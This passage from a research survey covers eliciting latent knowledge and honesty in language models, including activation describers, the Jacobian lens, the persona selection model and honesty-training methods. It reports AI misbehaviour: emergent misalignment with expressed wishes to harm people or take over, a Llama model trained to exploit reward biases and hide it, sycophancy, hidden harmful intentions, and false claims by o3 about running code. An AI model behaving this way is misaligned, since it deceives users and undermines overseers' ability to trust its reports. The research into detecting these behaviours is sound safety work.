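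In one of their cases, the visible text does conflict with what the target had worked out. Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had calculated 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account. A describer that simply repeated the visible tool result would have given 492. But it could also have reached 491 by recovering the problem and doing the arithmetic itself, so the second method's support matters more than the fact that the explanation was right.

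Changing the activations directly gives a more general test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied whether explanations reveal that a model suspects it is being tested when it doesn't say so. They compared tests with ordinary use, rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and steered the model's activations to change its suspicion. In all three experiments, the explanations mentioned testing more or less often, as expected. The text differed in the first two, so a describer guessing from it could have produced the same results. Steering changes the activations without rewriting the prompt, so it is better evidence that the describer reads the activations.

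### What a model can put into words

A perfect describer could still only report what words can express. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models from July 2026, estimates how much of a model's internal state the model itself is in a position to say. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, at the same position t and at later positions t′, averaged over a thousand prompts:

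J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The researchers use "J-space component" to mean the part of an activation that can be formed by combining a few of these token directions.

The lens can find concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scores highly in the middle layers. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 problems of this kind, the replacement produced the predicted answer 70% of the time. This evidence doesn't depend on a describer's judgment, because if the lens had identified the wrong concept, replacing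 it would not have changed the answer in the predicted way.

The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations, but it had most of the influence on what the model reported. The researchers split the representations of various concepts into the J-space component, which accounted for about 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. They then had the model think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and swapped in a different item. Swapping only the J-space component put the new item among the model's five likeliest answers 59% of the time, while swapping everything else did so only 5% of the time. This smaller effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

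In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the language was French when asked, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The intervention artificially produces the sign of latent knowledge that Christiano and colleagues suggested looking for. It shows that a language model can use one piece of information to predict text and another to report on it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that the J-space already exists after pretraining, so this division doesn't depend on training the model to be an assistant.

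Over 90% of the variation lies outside the J-space, but this does not mean that over 90% of what a model knows is inexpressible, because variation does not measure knowledge and the features outside the J-space are mostly about grammar and bookkeeping. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several words to name.

Some information enters the J-space only when a question requires it. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. This is encouraging for the single-model set-up, including designs in which a second persona inside the same model acts as the reporter, because a well-chosen question can make unspoken information available.

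An external describer receives the whole activation, so it isn't restricted to the J-space. But developers can train it only on answers someone can write down, so they couldn't use labels to teach it to explain nameless concepts like those Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero.

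## Chat assistants and the characters they play

A chat assistant needs no separate describer, because people question it directly. Post-training gives the base model a single voice, which might be that of a direct translator or a human simulator. Another possibility is that the network still predicts a character, as base models do, and the character happens to be honest.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, argue for something close to this last possibility in *The Persona Selection Model*. They extend the simulator view of base models to chat assistants. They suggest that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters, or personas, that the network can already simulate, and they call this character the Assistant. On this view, someone using a chat model is talking mainly to the Assistant, who is something like a character in a story that the network is writing.

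### Training examples as evidence about a character

Suppose developers train a model to give the reply y to the message x. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would say y in response to x, and they expect the training to make the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version of this view, fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule:

p(character | examples) ∝ p(character) × Π p(yᵢ | xᵢ, character).

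The first factor comes from pretraining, and each example then multiplies it by the probability that the character would have given that reply. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong, but it helps in working out what their account implies.

They also argue from inductive bias. A network that can simulate many people already has flexible machinery for pursuing goals in varied situations. This machinery fits post-training well, because nearly all of post-training consists of conversations in which the Assistant behaves as a helpful, knowledgeable person might. Gradient descent will probably adapt it rather than build something new, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses. Specifying an existing character also takes fewer bits than specifying a new kind of agent.

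The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on replies containing code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this experiment, reports that the models then also behaved badly on general questions, most noticeably GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. Some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the training data presented as educational.

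Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. The numbers below are invented. The second column gives the chance that each character would add a security hole without being asked.

| Character | Chance of adding a hole | Share before training | After one example | After four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 0.1% | 89.9% | 4.1% | Almost 0% |
| Careless | 20% | 10% | 92.2% | 28.1% |
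| Malicious | 80% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 71.9% |

If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters would write it, so the shares hardly change. Developers use this effect in inoculation prompting, which keeps the bad replies in the training data but rewrites the user's messages to request them. Marks and colleagues report that models trained this way on the same insecure code do not become broadly misaligned.

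One objection is that the persona account could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so if the fine-tuned models had remained well-meaning, someone could have said that the account predicted it. In the table, the careless programmer is by far the most likely after one example, and nobody has measured the real probabilities. A defender can answer that many of the training examples insert security holes for no apparent reason, which is unusual even in bad code. The account also implies only that malicious behaviour becomes more common, and it remains fairly rare in these models. The opposite result would be harder to explain in another case, where a model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

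### Features shared with other characters

If post-training selects an existing character, the network should represent the Assistant with features it already used for other speakers. Researchers look for such features with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its post-trained version too. Miles Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. Amplifying it makes the model behave worse, and suppressing it makes the model behave better. The same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that probes can read emotions equally well from base and instruction-tuned models.

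Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked at when such features form. They took 17 snapshots of a model called OLMo-3-7B during pretraining and studied four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. For each trait, they gave the model a description of someone who has it and a description of someone who lacks it, and had the model continue both. A judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or out of character. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two remaining groups,

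v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.

Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method only works on a model that can write coherently. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still changed the finished chat model's behaviour when Moskvoretskii and colleagues added them to its activations. Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were broadly similar, except that most of its vectors for evil had almost no effect after post-training.

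Of the four traits, sycophancy, or agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right, matters most for honesty. A sycophantic Assistant would act much like a human simulator, with the user in place of the evaluator. These results suggest that a model learns that character almost from the start of pretraining. The sycophancy vector still worked after post-training on preferences between replies, though it had less effect. However, none of the four traits is honesty itself, and a vector for how a speaker treats people doesn't show how much the speaker knows.

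Post-training also adds some features. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which these made up under 1% of the total, and mention that new features often concern refusals or responses to false information. They also warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would overestimate how much of the Assistant comes from pretraining.

### What training on honest answers selects

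The persona account provides a new argument for the translation reading. Developers can check only some of the Assistant's answers. But if honest replies are evidence of an honest character, training on them could make the Assistant honest on unchecked questions too, since an honest person tells the truth even when nobody can check. Human text describes many honest people, so such a character should be easy to select. Joshi and colleagues' truthful persona is a related idea, though it is more about writers who tend to be right than writers who are sincere.

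The same reasoning implies that training a model to tell small lies could make it dishonest in other situations. Developers who want a model to keep its system prompt secret could train it to answer either "I don't know" or "I can't say" when a user asks about the prompt. The first answer is false, and a character who gives it is one who lies when convenient. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend the second. They base this on a prediction and do not report an experiment that compares the two.

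Mistaken labels could cause a different problem. If the evaluator mistakes glass replicas for diamonds and rewards the answer "diamond", a liar or someone who wants to please the evaluator might give that answer, but so would an honest person who can't tell glass from diamond. Suppose the network initially considers an honest expert 1,000 times as likely as an honest person with the evaluator's blind spot. If the expert would call a replica a diamond 1% of the time and the other person 95% of the time, each mistaken label favours the second by a factor of 95. Two such labels make the person with the blind spot about nine times as likely as the expert. Correct labels on other questions don't reverse this, because both characters would give the same answers there.

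The resulting Assistant would be sincerely wrong about replicas, even if the network could recognise them. Its answers would match a human simulator's, as one would expect from the theorem on learnable mistakes. Selecting for honesty therefore doesn't protect against errors that an honest person could make.

### What the network knows and the Assistant does not

An honest character reports what it believes, but the network playing it may have inferred more. Suppose a manager gives a chat assistant an anonymous complaint and some old emails by two clerks, Ana and Ben, and asks which of them wrote the complaint. Its punctuation and rhythm resemble Ben's. The network assigns a 90% probability to Ben being the author, because inferring who wrote a text helps it predict the text. But it models the Assistant as a careful human reader, who would conclude nothing from such small similarities, so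 the Assistant says that there is no way to tell.

The network's inference would show up if it had to continue the complaint. Suppose Ben misspells "definitely" 60% of the time and Ana 2% of the time. Where the word comes next, the network gives the misspelling a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 54.2%. Someone who knew how often each clerk misspells the word could work backwards from this figure to the 90% probability that Ben is the author. The network has latent knowledge because its prediction uses a conclusion that the Assistant's answer leaves out. Nobody in the example has lied, but a direct translator would have said that the author was probably Ben.

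Training can close this gap if evaluators know who wrote each document and reward the model for naming the right author. When evaluators don't know, they will tend to reward the answer a careful human reader would give, because it sounds honest and would be honest if a person gave it.

The character can also describe actions that the system did not or could not take. OpenAI's o3 has sometimes claimed to have run code on its own external MacBook Pro, and a Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person. Marks and colleagues attribute such claims to the human characters the network draws on, since a person in the Assistant's position could well own a laptop. On this explanation, when a user asks what the system did, the answer describes what the character might have done.

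Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, measured a gap between what a network's probabilities reveal and what its Assistant can report. He gave the chat version of Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, a secret wish to harm the user, but told it to act helpful, harmless and honest because it had no opportunity. It then answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do with too much change from a cashier. Amram removed any answer that revealed the secret. He then gave the base version of Olmo 3 a transcript that began with a description of an assistant, and measured how probable it found each answer x under two descriptions, A and B:

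Λ(x) = log P(x | A) − log P(x | B).

One description mentioned the secret wish and the other was neutral. Summed over 30 answers, this score distinguished the secretly harmful assistant from an ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.94, where guessing gives 0.5. Amram showed the chat model itself the two possible instructions and asked which had produced each answer. It scored 0.36, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.48.

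These figures compare different networks, since the base model calculated the probabilities and the chat model answered the question. Another of Amram's tests used a single network. The chat model's probabilities, calculated with the true system prompts, perfectly separated an owl-loving assistant's answers from an eagle-loving one's, with only ten answers of each kind. When he asked the same model which assistant had written the answers, it reached just 0.69, even with thirty. The network contained information about the source that its Assistant did not give when asked.

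It is less clear whether this information amounts to knowledge, because Amram supplied both hypotheses and compared the probabilities himself, and the network may never make that comparison on its own. In the clerks example, by contrast, the network has already inferred the author. The method also sometimes fails. The base model scored only 0.52 in number sequences, where it could not distinguish a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship. Amram's main result is still useful evidence for the persona account, which implied beforehand that a base model should be able to recognise characters that post-trained models play.

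### Whether the Assistant accounts for everything

If the Assistant's traits explained all of a chat model's behaviour and the Assistant were honest, the gap in knowledge would be the only remaining concern. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether those traits explain all of it, and they describe several possibilities.

In the operating-system view, the network remains a neutral simulation engine, as in the simulator view of base models, and only the characters it simulates have goals. Post-training may change how the engine works, for instance by filtering some content, but doesn't give the engine goals.

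On the shoggoth view, named after an alien monster in horror fiction, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant like an actor wearing a mask. It could answer honestly for as long as that served its goals, and no amount of evidence about the Assistant's character would show when it would stop. In a milder version, the actor behind the mask is another human-like character.

The router view lies between these two. Post-training might develop a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks, possibly for a purpose that none of the characters has. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to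 Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so no character lies, but the system still withholds what it knows. A probe that detects lying characters might therefore miss this withholding, and nobody seems to have tested whether it would.

The available evidence doesn't settle the dispute. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the text as part of a file from a programming notebook. A base model might do the same, and a network with strong goals would presumably show them more often outside conversations. But post-training does affect what the model writes in voices other than the Assistant's. In another test, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task, with heads giving it one it likes and tails one it dislikes. When the model continued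 the user's message reporting the result, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variations, it consistently favoured the preferred task, while its base model was usually close to even. The network might have its own preferences, or the Assistant's preferences might affect how the model writes other characters.

More reinforcement learning could make the persona account less accurate. AlphaZero started from random weights and learned to pursue victory without any human character to copy, so reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour on its own. The persona account is most plausible when post-training mainly brings out abilities the base model already has. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. One study found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their pretraining data, while another found that small pretrained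 models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect much more post-training to leave more room for behaviour that belongs to no character. They did not notice the account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it is plausible that it will.

The kind of task matters as well as the amount of training. Marks and colleagues suggest that personas may fit less well when a system has to handle data unlike anything people write about, such as the output of industrial sensors. The SmartVault is such a system. Reinforcement learning might also keep the Assistant but gradually distort it, until it interprets "honest" more loosely than the people who chose the word intended.

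### A second persona that reports on the first

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, try to narrow the gap by adding a second persona whose only job is to report on the main one. They train this persona into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The main model answers the user with the adapter off, so the adapter can't change the answer. Developers then switch the adapter on and insert a sentence, such as one in which the model resolves to review its answer honestly. The second persona writes a review and ends it with "pass" or "fail".

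The training data must avoid a new form of the human-simulator problem. If someone who saw only the answer could have written the reviews, the second persona could learn to simulate that reviewer. Dietz and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write each task along with two system prompts, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. Claude then reviewed the answers knowing both prompts and which one had produced each answer. The full collection has 28,321 examples on 11 topics, from six models.

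The method was tested on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward and never admit it. One of these biases supposedly favours giving countries' populations in brackets. Half of the answers reviewed showed one of these biases.

| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
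| Ordinary Llama 3.3 without the adapter | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter trained on the ordinary model's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Adapter trained on the biased model's answers | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Ordinary model's answers, adapter off while reading | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
| Biased model's answers, adapter off while reading | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

The reviews often named the specific bias, and some cited a fictional Oxford study that an outside reader could not have known about. With the adapter on and no conversation to review, the model sometimes listed several of its biases. This is strong evidence that a second persona can report facts that the first learned to hide.

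The 96% is weaker evidence of how much the persona reads from the main model's internal states. The ordinary model caught almost half of the biased answers from the text alone, and it might have caught more with the reviewer training. In the most accurate versions, the adapter is also on while the model rereads the answer, so it changes the internal states that the persona is supposed to inspect. When the original states were left intact, the averages fell to 84.8% and 87.3%. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four wordings of the inserted sentence.

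Dietz and colleagues used a different experiment to estimate the role of self-knowledge. They trained one Gemma-based reviewer on Gemma's own answers and another on answers by Qwen, then swapped the system prompts so that they no longer matched the answers. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on Gemma's answers and by 4.5 points on Qwen's. Gemma can't use knowledge of its own reasoning on answers it didn't write, so they attribute 4.5 points of the drop on Gemma's answers to surface clues and the remaining 4.7 to that knowledge. The subtraction assumes that the two effects add up, and they call the result approximate.

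The method generalised to most kinds of misconduct that were missing from its training. For Qwen3-14B, it was right on 90.6% of cases from new topics, compared with 81.0% for linear probes. Invented statistics were the exception, and reviewers detected them very poorly unless trained on them directly. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. This exception matters for ELK, which mostly concerns facts about the world. It may be easier for a model to report that it flattered a user than to report which of its statements it has reason to doubt.

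### Asking for a better evaluator

Training the second persona still requires someone to write reviews. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* assumes that all available feedback has flaws. It labels every training example with a description of the evaluator, including the evaluator's faults. After training, developers ask for answers suited to a better evaluator than any in the data. They hope the model will associate the faults with the evaluators it was trained on and leave them out of its answers.

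In the first experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political texts written from strongly or moderately progressive or conservative viewpoints, with no neutral texts. They then asked for unbiased writing on new pairs of prompts. The model trained with correct labels was even-handed on 64.8% of the pairs, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels, so the content of the labels mattered. The original model, which had not been trained on the slanted texts, was even-handed on 82.0%. The labels therefore undid only part of the harm. The judge was a model closely related to the one that wrote the training texts.

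The second experiment tested agreement with the user. The model saw a simple sum with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. Correcting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while agreeing with it earned s, a measure of how suggestible the evaluator was. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. After training, the label described the evaluator as not suggestible at all, a level the model had never seen.

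Models trained with correct labels accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models without labels. In six of the nine training runs behind the 21.6% average, the model learned to follow the label, but in the other three it remained about as agreeable as before.

The reward makes this test easier than it looks. Correcting the user already earns more than agreeing whenever s is below 1, so a model with labels can learn during training that strict evaluators reward honesty. The final label only extends that pattern. If s is spread evenly over its range, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so the reward gives a model without labels no incentive to correct users. But for the questions that matter most in ELK, no evaluator in the training data would reward the true answer.

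It is also uncertain how a model would respond to a label that describes a perfect evaluator. It could report its own conclusions, or it could predict what the most careful evaluator in human writing would accept. The two approaches would give the same answer on simple sums but different answers on the cause of stomach ulcers in 1980, when doctors did not yet know that bacteria cause many of them.

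### Writing the Assistant into pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) add a character to the pretraining text, while the other methods work with the characters that ordinary text has supplied. They inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the pretraining documents, in which an assistant with a fixed set of values comments on what it has just read. Another language model wrote the reflections, following a written constitution. The reflections average 53 tokens and together add only 0.55% to the training text. Post-training then uses conversations in the same style to connect the chat assistant to the character from pretraining.

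Minder and colleagues tested whether timing matters by training otherwise matched models with the reflections included throughout pretraining, only near its end, or not at all. One test presented moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, such as whether to report invented results in a drug trial when the drug might save lives. In the larger models, which had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens, including the reflections from the start led to the risky option being chosen 19 percentage points less often than including them only late. In smaller models, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, the difference was about 4 points. The models trained on the reflections from the start also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest.

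Most of the improvement on the dilemmas disappeared when ordinary post-training conversations replaced the matching ones. But some of what the early models had learned carried over. When Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, these models still cited it 21% as often as before, while a model without the reflections never did.

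After fine-tuning on chemistry texts, all the models followed the constitution less well, though the early ones still followed it better than the others. Every version also became much less resistant to requests designed to get around its safety training, but mixing in 5% safety examples restored that resistance. Minder and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning and leave open whether the connection would hold after such training. They point out that some laboratories already use about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

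The researchers conclude that post-training can't install values that a model did not learn in pretraining, which is more than their experiments show. They tried one main post-training recipe, with 300,000 conversations, on models far smaller than current assistants. They also measured values mostly through the probabilities the models gave to fixed options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when asked open-ended questions.

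The most useful result for the choice between translation and simulation is that developers can change which characters a network learns, so the effect of pretraining isn't fixed by what people have written. But even if an assistant values truthfulness, what it says could differ from what the network has worked out. The model that wrote the reflections could demonstrate honesty, but it had no access to what the new network would work out, so it could not supply examples of a character who reports exactly that.
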